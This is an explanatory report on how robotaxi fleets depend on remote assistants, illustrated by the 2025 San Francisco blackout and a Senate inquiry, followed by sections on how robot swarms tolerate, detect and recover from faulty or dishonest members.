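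The numbers are invented, and they leave out some things that would help, such as cars resolving requests themselves before anyone answers. Waymo's cars do this for most requests, according to Particle News, which summarised a letter from the company. The numbers also leave out some problems, since a car waiting at a junction blocks those behind it, and cars in other cities would join the same queue if they share the same assistants.

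Goodall considers a more extreme case in which all American driving is automated. About 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could meet ordinary demand for the whole country. But if something stopped every car in Boston at once, 147,000 cars would need help.

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) calculates how many staff a robotaxi fleet needs when requests arrive in batches. Even with batches of 500, the most extreme case it considers, a fleet of 1,000 cars needs at most one operator per car. That is no worse than ordinary taxis, which need a driver for each car, but the robotaxi business depends on having far fewer people than cars.

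### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars.

The most detailed account is a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some of them back because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and told the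 cars to park or return.

Between noon and 11 p.m. the cars had 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. The Commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds from which a car cannot proceed without outside help, although Waymo says nobody can be sure in every case that the help was necessary. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, also counts more than 1,500 cars. Both seem to have mistaken stoppages for vehicles. Only 829 Waymos entered the area during those hours, an average of 1.9 stoppages each. A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had been there.

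The figure of 1,593 is also an imprecise measure of the queue, because it includes cars held up by ordinary traffic and leaves out waits of less than two minutes. The stoppages add up to at least 53 hours, but Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. The other stoppages numbered at most 63, which is close to the number of cars that people had to retrieve. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks made 62 of these retrievals. Some of these cars had already parked out of the way.

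Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. This is good evidence that the driving software could usually cope. But the 1,593 long stops still amount to one for every four or five crossings, though some may have had nothing to do with traffic lights.

The queue also affected people trying to report the problem. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, and one dispatcher spent the 53 minutes on hold mentioned earlier. Mayor Daniel Lurie reached Waymo's executives almost immediately, according to the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, but a city can't rely on its mayor's calls to get blocked junctions cleared. One of the two fire crews that Waymos blocked was on its way to the substation fire.

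Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline mostly supports him. Waymo had five hours of warning that traffic lights were out, and took nearly an hour to suspend the service once requests surged. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, explained that the company had wanted passengers to finish their trips. It had also expected the power back sooner, because the utility's estimates were too optimistic. Still, the confirmation check was part of the cars' software, and Waymo had kept it as the fleet grew. A check that takes someone 20 seconds can stop several hundred cars, even though it is harmless with 50.

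At a conference with the Commission on 9 January, Waymo treated the count of stoppages as confidential and said its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the count three weeks later.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations. The company has also improved its staffing for major incidents, given hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritize urgent problems. Cooper said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that a line would always be open for large-scale events, but at the city's hearing in March he could not say how many people the company had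 added. The Presidio jam in July was caused by crowds and traffic rather than dark lights, so it was not a fair test of the software changes.

### The Senate inquiry

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The inquiry led to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

All seven refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. This is the most important gap, because without that figure nobody outside the companies can calculate neglect time, and therefore fan-out. Markey wants the figure mainly to measure how autonomous the cars are, but it would be at least as useful for estimating how many cars a team can support when something goes wrong.

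The report also criticises network delays. The average time for data to travel from the vehicle to the operator ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional. The worst cases were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. At Waymo the median is 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

Such delays matter mainly in remote driving, where research cited in the report suggests that 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. Tesla is the company that allows remote driving, at up to 10 mph, so its figures would have been especially useful, but it gave none. In the blackout, Waymo's cars waited for minutes because nobody was free to help them, so a delay of a tenth of a second made no difference.

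Waymo is the only one of the seven with assistants abroad. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reports that those in the Philippines need a local driving licence and a certain level of English, but not an American licence. Markey objects that they may not know American road rules, which is a reasonable concern because they advise cars on those rules. Training and testing the assistants could address it without moving the jobs. Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, told the San Francisco hearing that the assistants' location played no part in the blackout, and the queue arithmetic supports him.

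The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", and Waymo said that its system can reject suggestions.

A case in Austin on 12 January 2026 is evidence against relying on a remote assistant to answer correctly. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", received the wrong answer and drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

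Markey asks in his report whether the assistant held an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The NTSB says the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so this case does not support the complaint about overseas staff. The investigators had not determined the probable cause when they published these findings in March. They also did not report how busy the assistant was or what the pictures showed.

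More generally, the safeguard that the companies cite is weakest in the cases that people decide. A car can overrule bad advice when its confidence in what it detects is high, but it usually requests help because its confidence is low. If a wrong answer would be dangerous, the car could wait for a second opinion before moving, which would take another 20 seconds of somebody's time.

### Ways to shorten the queue

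The example of 1,000 cars can be used to compare the remedies. These are averages, and chance would make the real queue vary:

| Change | Cars each person can support | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 510 |
| 70 more assistants | 7 | 20 |
| Each request takes 10 seconds | 13 | 90 |
| Cars send requests half as often | 13 | 90 |
| Cars send requests a third as often | 19 | almost none |
| Urgent requests go first | 7 | 510 |
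| 300 fewer cars in the area | 7 | 210 |

Extra staff work well if they arrive in time. The example needs 143 people, 73 more than are on duty, and the queue nearly reaches its full length within five minutes. People on call at home would probably log in too late to prevent the queue, though they could help clear it. Keeping them at their desks means paying for twice the staff every day to cover a few bad evenings. Jain said that Waymo can increase the supply of assistants to meet demand, but without a number or a response time, we can't tell whether this would be enough. The hearing also discussed paying firms such as DoorDash to send helpers to stalled cars. These helpers could move a car stuck in the road, but they would not shorten the queue of questions.

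Faster answers reduce safety. In the experiment by Colley and colleagues, choosing from ready-made paths took fewer steps than drawing one. Answering a yes-or-no question is quicker still, but the Austin assistant got such a question wrong. A target of ten seconds for each answer might well lead to more such mistakes, particularly with hundreds of cars waiting.

Waymo has mostly chosen to reduce the number of requests, which is the cheapest remedy and probably the best one for dark traffic lights. Its cars must therefore cross some junctions where they would previously have waited for an assistant's check. Whether that is safe depends on how often assistants used to say no. If it was once in 10,000 requests, the check added little, but if it was once in 50, removing it could cause crashes. Waymo must have this figure, but doesn't give it in its filing or its blog post.

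Marking a region as having no power also does not help cars in other emergencies, when they may meet smoke, floodwater or fallen masonry. In an article carried by the Cyprus Mail, Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow" and argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

Grouping decisions could help with a wider range of emergencies. If 50 cars need help with the same closed road, one person can make a single decision for all of them, which cuts the interaction time per car from 20 seconds to less than half a second. The swarm commanders in the army exercises worked in much this way. Grouping would also suit jams in which vehicles block one another.

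Giving one answer to a group of cars creates a new common cause of failure. The wrong answer in Austin sent one car past a school bus, but a wrong answer to a group could send 50 cars into a flooded underpass. Operators can limit this risk by grouping only cars that face the same obstacle, letting each answer expire after a few minutes and having a second person confirm it. If two people each spend 20 seconds on an answer for 50 cars, they use less than a second per car, so there is little excuse for skipping the confirmation.

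Automatic triage leaves 510 cars in the queue but changes the order in which they get help. A car with an ambulance behind it could get the next free assistant, and with 70 people working, the average wait for one is well under a second. Recognising that car is difficult because a blocked ambulance may look much like a delivery van to the software, and the best information often comes from the crew on the telephone. A hotline with its own staff, who cannot be pulled away to answer cars, is therefore worth more than its small size suggests. Mahmood described a "massive" gap between a hold of about 50 minutes and the 30 seconds that a new state law would allow.

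The remaining option is to have fewer cars on the street when the trouble starts. Waymo's new alert should help the company suspend service sooner, but a suspended car still has to cross dark junctions to reach its depot or find somewhere to park. Removing cars, like setting up an exclusion zone, has to start early, and on 20 December Waymo had several hours to do it.

Missy Cummings, who led the drone study, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. A sensible condition would be to show how many cars the staff on duty can support during a blackout or an earthquake. In the example, 70 people could support only 490 cars in such an emergency, even if they comfortably handle 3,000 on a normal day.

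## Does a swarm keep working when some of its robots break?

Supporters of robot swarms have long argued that they are hard to stop. Each robot is simple, so it has few parts that can fail. If one does fail, many others can do its work. A swarm also has no help desk that could be overloaded and no central controller whose loss would halt every robot.

In *Safety in Numbers* (2006), Winfield and Nembrini observed that researchers often claim swarms keep working when some robots break, but less often support the claim. They then looked for ways to make one particular swarm fail. Most faults did little harm, but a robot that had only partly failed could stop the whole group.

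### A robot with dead motors

The swarm has to find a beacon and surround it. Millard (2016) describes its rules in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*. By default, each robot drives straight ahead, and it keeps broadcasting its own identity number and those of the robots it can hear. When it loses contact with a neighbour, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours can still hear the lost one. If no more than two or three can, the robot is probably leaving the group, so it turns round. When it gains a new neighbour, it picks a random heading.

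These rules keep the swarm together. Each robot also has a very crude light sensor, which detects whether the beacon's light falls on the robot but not where the light comes from. A lit robot turns back whenever it loses any neighbour, and any robot that loses a lit neighbour also turns back. As a result, the swarm drifts towards the beacon and surrounds it, which no robot could do alone.

Winfield and Nembrini carried out a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and work out what each would do to the whole system. They considered six faults, each in a small number of robots:

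| What fails | Worst effect on the swarm |
|---|---|
| Motors | Holds the swarm in place |
| Radio | The robot wanders off alone |
| Obstacle sensors | The robot hits obstacles or the beacon |
| Beacon sensor | None of note |
| Control system | Could hold the swarm in place |
| Everything | None of note |

They checked each fault against five things the swarm does, such as staying together and avoiding obstacles. Only six of the 30 combinations were serious, and all six involved the motors or the control system. But a control fault is unlikely to hold the swarm back, because the program is very simple and drives the robot forward by default.

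In a *partial failure*, a robot loses one function but keeps acting on and communicating with the others. For example, its motors may die while its radio still works. The other robots still count it as a neighbour, so when they move towards the beacon and lose contact with the failed robot, they turn round and come back, and the swarm stays where it is. Losing all power, the most serious failure for a robot, is one of the least serious for the swarm, because the robot sends nothing and its neighbours drop it from their lists and carry on.

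### Ten robots in an arena

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), Bjerknes and Winfield tested that theoretical reasoning on ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots that many laboratories use.

Radios with a sharp limit to their range are difficult to build, so the e-pucks followed different rules based on infrared light. Each robot emits infrared light and senses the light of nearby robots. If it has not avoided another robot for a set time, it turns towards the middle of the lights around it. A robot in the beacon's light also keeps a larger distance from its neighbours than one in shadow. The robots at the front therefore keep moving away from those behind them, and the swarm slowly moves towards the beacon.

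When one robot's motors fail, its infrared lights stay on, and the other robots still include them when they estimate where the middle of the swarm is. In the trials this often pulled the swarm apart. In one trial, two robots got away early and ended up between the beacon and the rest, where they blocked some of the light and weakened the pull towards the beacon. Most of the others escaped only after those two had drifted aside, and one working robot never got away.

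The swarm took an average of 879 seconds, nearly 15 minutes, to get clear of a single broken robot. When two robots failed at the same time, it reached the beacon in only six of ten trials, and did so slowly. Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely (the 95% interval is about 26% to 88%), but it is hard to call a swarm robust if two failed motors can stop it that often.

Bjerknes called the escape "self-repair". Millard rightly considers the term misleading, because the swarm has left the broken robot behind without repairing it.

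### When more robots help

The obvious remedy is to add spare robots. The *k-out-of-N model* describes a system of N parts that works as long as at least k of them do. If each part works with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance that the system works = the sum of C(N, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(N − i) for every i from k to N

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. Suppose 90% of the robots must work and p is 0.95. A swarm of ten succeeds if all ten work (0.95^10 = 0.599) or if exactly nine do (10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 = 0.315), which makes 0.914 in total. The same sum for other cases gives:

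| Chance that one robot works | 10 robots | 50 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

In a large swarm, the share of working robots is nearly always close to p, the chance that any one robot is working. Adding robots therefore makes success almost certain if p is comfortably above the share the task needs, and failure almost certain if p is below it.

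The calculation also assumes that robots fail independently, which is optimistic when they all run copies of the same program. If there is a 2% chance that a single bug stops every robot, the probability that the swarm keeps working cannot exceed 98%, however many robots it has.

For a real robot, p falls with time. Bjerknes and Winfield took their failure rate, one failure every eight hours on average, from a two-year survey of 13 robots. They first considered robots that fail completely, and assumed that the swarm needs five of its ten members to keep moving. Under these assumptions, the swarm's reliability starts to fall quickly after about 100 minutes. At the measured speed of 12.4 centimetres a minute, the swarm travels a little over 100 metres before too few robots are left.

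Their second calculation assumes the worst kind of partial failure, the dead motor. They argue that a larger swarm takes longer to get clear of a broken robot, because it moves more slowly and has further to go. If ten robots need 879 seconds, they assume that N robots need 87.9 × N seconds, and more robots can break in the meantime. They also assume that 90% must keep working, because a swarm of ten could reliably cope with only one broken member. With these constants, we can calculate the chance that enough robots still work by the time the swarm gets clear:

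| Robots | Time to get clear | One failure per 8 hours | One failure per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 50 | 73 minutes | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 146 minutes | practically 0 | 0.63 |

This is why Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that reliability falls quickly as a swarm grows. Their result contradicts the idea that numbers alone provide safety. But the size at which reliability becomes a problem depends heavily on the hardware. With one failure per robot every eight hours, the expected share of working robots drops below 90% at about 35 robots. A later survey found one failure every 24 hours, which raises that threshold to about 104 robots. With one failure every 1,000 hours, it is more than 4,000. A swarm of 50 well-built robots might never come near the limit.

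The figures for large swarms are also extrapolations from trials with ten robots. Nobody has shown that a swarm of 100 needs 90 of its robots working, or that the time to get clear grows linearly. Bjerknes and Winfield expect partial failures to do less harm where robots work in parallel and do not have to move as a group.

### Harm beyond the lost robot

*Swarm Performance Indicators* (Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert, 2023) studies a job closer to waste collection. In its simulation, 25 robots search a ten-metre-square store for items that users request and carry them to a delivery area. The robots have no map. A robot in the delivery area broadcasts a timer set at zero, and its neighbours pass on how long ago they were in that area. A robot carrying a requested item heads for the neighbour with the lowest time.

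The paper proposes two measures, which other researchers often confuse. A swarm is *robust* to a fault if its output falls by a smaller percentage than the number of working robots does. It is *fault tolerant* if it does better with the faulty robots present than it would if somebody took them away. In symbols, if m robots out of N are faulty:

robustness = (output with faults − normal output) / normal output + m/N

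fault tolerance = (output with faults − output without those m robots) / normal output

In both cases, a result above zero is good. Milner and colleagues tested four faults, each in one, two or three robots, and counted the items delivered in 500 seconds. With no faults, the swarm delivered 39 items.

| Condition | 1 robot | 2 robots | 3 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken away | 39 | 35 | 36 |
| Always signals that it is in the delivery area | 41 | 38 | 35 |
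| Cannot pick up items | 40 | 41 | 35 |
| Cannot communicate | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Cannot deliver items | 39 | 15 | 12 |

The measures give different results when three robots, 12% of the swarm, report a false position. Output falls by 10%, less than the share of faulty robots, so the swarm is robust. But it delivers 35 items with the faulty robots and would have delivered 36 without them, so it is not fault tolerant, and an operator should remove them.

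A difference of one item means little in practice. With two robots that could not pick anything up, output rose from 39 items to 41, presumably by chance. The drop from 39 to 15 is far too large to be chance. Two robots that could pick up items but not hand them over, 8% of the swarm, cut output by 62%. The swarm has to deliver items in the order of the requests, so a robot that holds the next item and cannot hand it over makes all the others wait.

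This fault stops the other robots because their work depends on an item that only the faulty robot holds, whereas the dead motors physically anchored them. To judge whether a swarm can lose members, an operator should therefore look for such dependencies in the task as well as in the robots. Adding robots would not remove this dependency, and extra robots eventually get in the way. In the same simulation without faults, 100 robots delivered 74 items and 150 delivered only 69.

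### Switching robots off

Newer experiments remove many more robots, and the swarms keep working well. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) tested a design between a swarm and a centrally controlled group. Each robot takes instructions from one other robot, in a chain that leads up to a single "brain" robot, which sets the goals. The robots form this hierarchy themselves, using only local communication, and if the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it.

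Zhu and colleagues remotely triggered failures in real drones and ground robots in an arena. When a ground robot failed, the others stayed connected and finished the mission. When a drone failed, some of the ground robots below it in the hierarchy were cut off, but the rest continued. The team then simulated 65 robots, giving each a one-in-three or two-in-three chance of failing permanently, and ran 50 trials at each level. In every trial, the remaining robots regrouped and carried on, not counting working robots that had got stuck.

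They also disabled every robot's vision, or every robot's radio, for up to 30 seconds. This is a common-cause failure, which spare robots do not help with. The swarm recovered in every trial and never left more than three of its 65 members behind. The result is encouraging and more relevant to a city than most, since dust or radio interference could affect many robots at once. But the loss was temporary, and a waste robot travelling at 40 km/h would cover more than 300 metres in 30 seconds, so on a street it would need to stop and then find the others again.

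The hierarchy forms less reliably in large swarms. Groups of up to 125 simulated robots always formed in the time allowed, but about a fifth of the trials with 220 to 250 robots did not finish. The hierarchy also gives one robot, the brain, unusual influence. The tests show that the swarm can replace a brain that shuts down, but one that kept giving instructions with a faulty compass would be harder to handle.

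Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, use a trained neural network instead of a hierarchy. Their system, PhySwarm, treats the swarm a little like a fluid. The network in each robot adjusts how strongly the robot moves towards a goal, how much it spreads away from crowded places, and how readily it switches between jobs such as searching and carrying. They disabled robots during three simulated tasks without retraining the network:

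- In foraging, the remaining robots went on carrying food to the nest, but more slowly.
- In a narrow corridor, the formation became more ragged and then recovered.
- In search and rescue, the chain of robots that relays messages weakened but did not break.

The foraging result is weaker than its graph may suggest. The graph plots the total amount delivered so far, which can only rise or stay level, so the useful information is how much the slope drops. The formation's recovery is better evidence, because the error could have stayed high. Jin and colleagues describe the tests as representative, not as a worst-case guarantee, and say the system still needs long field trials.

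In both studies, a failed robot stops taking part. According to the 2006 analysis, that is the easiest failure for a swarm to survive. The new results therefore strengthen the part of the robustness claim that already had fairly good support. They provide much less evidence about robots that only partly work, a state many robots will pass through. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) points out that many faults build up gradually, so a robot may spend hours with a weak motor or a dirty sensor before it stops taking part.

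### Three broken waste collectors

The Urban Swarms simulation of waste collection had 35 robots in its main example and no breakdowns, so the following account of how breakdowns would affect it is an inference from the other studies.

Redundancy works best when a broken robot pulls in beside a wall and stops working without sending a signal. If a town needs 30 robots and has exactly 30, each with a 95% chance of lasting an eight-hour shift, the chance that all of them last is only 21%. Adding five spares is reasonable because it raises the chance that at least 30 last to 99%.

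The 95% assumption is demanding, though, because it requires the robots to average about 156 hours between failures. If they averaged 24 hours, about ten of the 35 would be out of action by the end of the shift.

A robot may break down in the middle of an alley too narrow for others to pass. *Fast Uniform Dispersion of a Crash-prone Swarm* (Amir and Bruckstein, 2019) gives a mathematical proof that seems reassuring here. Its robots enter an unknown area one at a time and spread out until there is one at every location. Even if an adversary chooses which robots crash, and when, the guaranteed finishing time grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − c), where c measures how frequent crashes are, so at c = 0.5 it is twice as long as with no crashes. In one simulated run, 56% of the robots that entered crashed, and the rest still covered all 62 locations.

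But the proof assumes that a crashed robot does not block the way. That is reasonable for a drone that falls to the ground, or where the other robots can go round the wreck or push it aside, but it is false in the alley. A robot that fails there closes the route to every bin beyond it and, if the alley is a dead end, also puts every robot on the far side out of service. The robots no longer fail independently, so the k-out-of-N sum also overestimates the swarm's reliability.

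The trails could make this worse, because a strong trail into the alley keeps attracting robots until it fades. A robot that turns round at the wreck could also strengthen the trail, because the last tag it read is the one at the mouth of the alley, and the update rule passes on a share of the strongest trail on that tag. A programmer who anticipated this could easily prevent it by treating a robot that turns back as a special case.

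The third robot drives normally, but its fill sensor is jammed, so it reports a full bin as empty. How much this matters depends on what the other robots do with the report. Under the trail rule, the faulty robot only fails to strengthen the trail. The other 34 still find the waste and strengthen the trail, so the harm is probably small. The warehouse robots that gave a false position also did little damage.

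A small change in the design would make the same fault serious. To save trips, a robot that finds an empty bin might leave a note for the others to skip it for six hours. If the faulty robot came past every five hours, the note would never expire. If its round included 40 of the 274 bins, about 15% of the bins would get no service even though 97% of the robots were working properly. By the standard of Milner and colleagues, such a swarm is not robust to this fault. Adding a sixth or seventh spare robot would not help, because it would also obey the notes. The robots would have to compare the faulty robot's reports with those from another source.

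### From the arena to the street

The mechanisms in these studies apply to city streets better than the numbers do. The fifteen minutes needed to get clear of a broken robot is specific to ten e-pucks following one set of rules. Waste-collecting robots don't need to stay close together, so a broken one would not anchor the others in quite the same way. But in any swarm whose robots respond to one another's signals, a robot can stop doing its job and still send signals, and the designer should work through that case for each signal.

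Simulations are less useful for predicting how often robots will fail and how, because researchers choose which faults to insert and how many, and their trials typically last minutes. On a street, rain gets into connectors, people kick robots, and a wheel may slip on wet leaves for weeks before it jams. The average times between failures of eight and 24 hours come from surveys of older robots. A commercial machine ought to do much better, but operators would need to measure how much better.

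The experiments measure success by whether the swarm reaches its beacon, delivers its items or keeps its formation. In a town, it also matters where the broken robots stop. A broken e-puck on an arena floor is in nobody's way once the others have moved on, but a broken tricycle may block a crossing or a fire hydrant even if the rest of the swarm keeps working.

Somebody has to fetch the broken robots, even if the others keep working. If each robot runs for an average of 156 hours between failures, a swarm of 35 leaves a broken one on the street about every four and a half hours of operation. A robot that fails silently cannot report its location, so the crew may have to search for it.

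## How can a group find a faulty or dishonest member?

The waste robot with the jammed fill sensor reports every full bin as empty. To keep it from misleading the others, the group has to notice that its reports are wrong (detection), work out which part has failed (diagnosis), and then repair, replace or ignore the robot (recovery). Most swarm research deals with detection. In *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe and Millard (2023) knew of no work on diagnosis in swarms except their own.

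### Who does the checking

A robot can check its own motors and battery with little extra effort, because it already measures them. In O'Keeffe and Millard's simulation, five robots dig a tunnel and record how much power they draw. If the median of about five seconds of readings exceeds a set limit, the software treats this as a sign of dirt or wear and sends the robot back for maintenance. A single odd reading barely moves the median, so it doesn't raise an alarm. The robots keep separate records for driving and digging, so the record that triggers the alarm also shows which of the two is affected.

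Self-checks work badly when they rely on data from the faulty part. The jammed fill sensor returns 0%, a normal reading for a bin, but another robot that visits the same bin can expose the error. O'Keeffe and Millard's robots check their ranging sensors in a similar way. Each sends out an ultrasonic signal, and every neighbour within two metres should confirm receiving it.

Some checks by neighbours only catch robots that have stopped working completely. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) describes an older method in which all the robots flash their lights in step. A robot without power stops flashing, but one with a jammed sensor would keep flashing.

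A central monitor can compare every robot with every other over weeks. If one robot reports 4% of its bins as full and the others report 30% on the same streets, its sensor is suspect, even if no two robots were ever at the same bin together. But the monitor cannot check a robot that has lost its connection, and if the monitor itself fails, the whole fleet loses this check.

Few robots can repair themselves or each other, so recovery usually means restarting the faulty one, sending it home or switching it off where it stands. Switching it off keeps a partly failed robot from misleading the others, but it leaves an obstacle in the street.

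### When most machines share the fault

In *behavioural outlier detection*, robots summarise their behaviour as a few numbers, such as speed and distance to their neighbours, and compare these numbers. They treat behaviour that most of them share as normal and anything else as a fault, so they do not need a list of possible faults.

Suppose ten robots pass the same full bin after frost has jammed the fill sensors on seven of them. Those seven report 0% and the other three report 90%. The majority rule would classify the bin as empty and the three working robots as faulty. A system that switches off outliers would then disable the only robots with working sensors.

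If each of ten sensors had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that six or more would be faulty is less than three in a million. But frost or a bad software update can affect all of them at once. Once most of Waymo's fleet had the release with the school-bus defect, a car that waited correctly because it still ran the older version could have been the one that differed from the majority.

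The remedy is to compare the robots with a standard outside the group. An operator could weigh each load at the depot, or send every robot past a test bin known to be full. Millard's method compares a robot's observed behaviour with a simulation of what a healthy robot would do, so it doesn't depend on the majority. However, if the simulation runs the same program as the robots, it will have the same bugs.

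### Leaving before the breakdown

In *Anticipating Degradation*, James O'Keeffe of the University of York tested whether robots should go in for repair before anything fails. His simulated two-wheeled robots collect items in an arena ten metres square and carry them to a base. The condition of each motor and sensor, d, starts at 1. Every second it has a chance of between 1% and 15% of falling by 0.01. Then:

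speed = top speed / (1 + e^(−5(2d − 1)))

sensing range = 4 metres × √d

At first, a worn motor compensates by drawing more power. It still reaches 88% of top speed at d = 0.7, but only 50% at 0.5 and 12% at 0.3. Detecting the wear early therefore matters a good deal. A delivery robot one kilometre from its depot needs 11 minutes to get home at 1.5 metres per second, but more than an hour and a half at 12% of that speed.

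O'Keeffe compared two policies for worn robots. Under the predictive policy, the robot drives back to the base for repair or replacement, and nobody replaces it if it doesn't get there. Under the reactive policy, the robot shuts down where it is and a new one starts from the base.

With perfect knowledge of d, the predictive policy usually worked best when robots left for the base at a condition between 0.6 and 0.8. Leaving earlier wasted time on trips, and leaving later meant a slow return. The reactive policy worked best at 0.3 to 0.6, because every early shutdown added an obstacle. Disabled robots also tended to cluster, because working robots took longer to get round them and so were more likely to break down beside them. In a second arena with corridors two metres wide, disabled robots sometimes stopped the work completely.

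O'Keeffe then used a realistic detector, which compares each robot's recent behaviour with that of the others and with known fault patterns. Half of its motor alarms came at a condition of 0.63 or higher. The table shows how many more items the robots collected under the predictive policy, if they knew their own position:

| Arena | Robots | Compared with reactive, same detector | Compared with reactive, best timing |
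|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 5 | +64% | −6% |
| Open | 10 | +110% | −3% |
| Open | 20 | +137% | +6% |
| Corridors | 5 | +76% | −16% |
| Corridors | 10 | +65% | −1% |
| Corridors | 20 | +96% | +20% |

The large gains in the third column are not a fair comparison of the policies, because the detector raised the alarm at about the right time for driving home but too early for shutting down. The predictive policy did about as well as a well-timed reactive one in the open, and was clearly better only with 20 robots in the corridors. It did badly (−78%) with five robots that had to stay in contact to find their way, because five were too few for that method.

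The simulation probably understates the advantage for a real operator. Its robots wear out in minutes, so they spend a large share of their time going in for repair. A street robot that wears out over months would lose very little time to repairs, and the operator would keep the robot. Prediction doesn't help with sudden damage, such as a kick or a collision.

### Ninety-six robots on one site

Operators of real fleets seldom publish fault records. One exception is *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, which covers 96 real robots. These two-armed AgiBot machines pack phones into boxes at a single site, not on city streets, while people reset the tables and watch for danger. Servers collect the robots' attempts, use them to improve one shared control program and send the updated program to every robot.

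During one working day, with an hour off for lunch, the researchers recorded 30 incidents on 22 robots. Nineteen began with a computing or network fault, nine with hardware such as joints or batteries, and two with a robot that was not ready. Some incidents shared a cause. For example, four robots stopped within two minutes of each other when a computer ran out of memory. Counting incidents that began within two minutes of each other as a single event gives 19 fault events, or one every 22 minutes.

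The fleet lost 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours, or 1.3%, to the incidents. The true loss may be closer to 2%, because the figure seems to leave out most of the time after the four robots with the memory fault stopped working for the day. Both figures count only time lost to faults. On average, 31 of the 96 robots were not working at any moment, largely because they were waiting for people to reset their tables.

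This is one incident per robot every 22 hours, close to the 24 hours between failures in an older survey of mobile robots. The match may be a coincidence, since the machines and faults are very different, but it suggests that frequent small faults are still normal.

The loss was small because the control software restarted only the affected robot. If N robots each have λ fault events an hour, and every event stops the whole fleet for t hours, then:

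share of time available = 1 / (1 + N × λ × t)

At the measured rate of 0.0288 events per robot-hour, if each event restarted the whole fleet for ten minutes, a fleet of 96 robots would be available 68% of the time and a fleet of 1,024 only 17%. With local restarts, the expected loss stays at 1.3% at any fleet size if the fault rate and repair times do not change.

The software can't detect from outside whether an unresponsive process has crashed or is only slow, so it ends the process and starts a new one. It also discards any instruction the servers calculated for the old process, because the robot may have moved since. A mistaken restart wastes at most one attempt at packing a phone. Restarting a slow but working control process in a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h would be much more dangerous.

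### Averaging when some values are false

A member has a *Byzantine fault* if it sends false or inconsistent information, whether on purpose or by accident, as the robot with the jammed sensor does. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them may be traitors.

Swarms often agree on a number by averaging. Each robot repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. This works well if every robot is honest, but a single robot that never changes its value can eventually pull all the others' values to its own.

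*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for limiting the damage false members can do, called W-MSR ("weighted mean subsequence reduced"). The designer chooses F, the number of false members to tolerate. At each step, a robot discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below it. If there are fewer than F values on one side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages its own value with those that remain.

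Suppose a robot holds the value 42 and receives 40, 44, 45 and 100. Plain averaging gives (42 + 40 + 44 + 45 + 100) / 5 = 54.2. With F = 1, the robot discards 100 and 40 and gets (42 + 44 + 45) / 3 = 43.7. It discards the 40, which was honest, because it can't tell which robots are lying.

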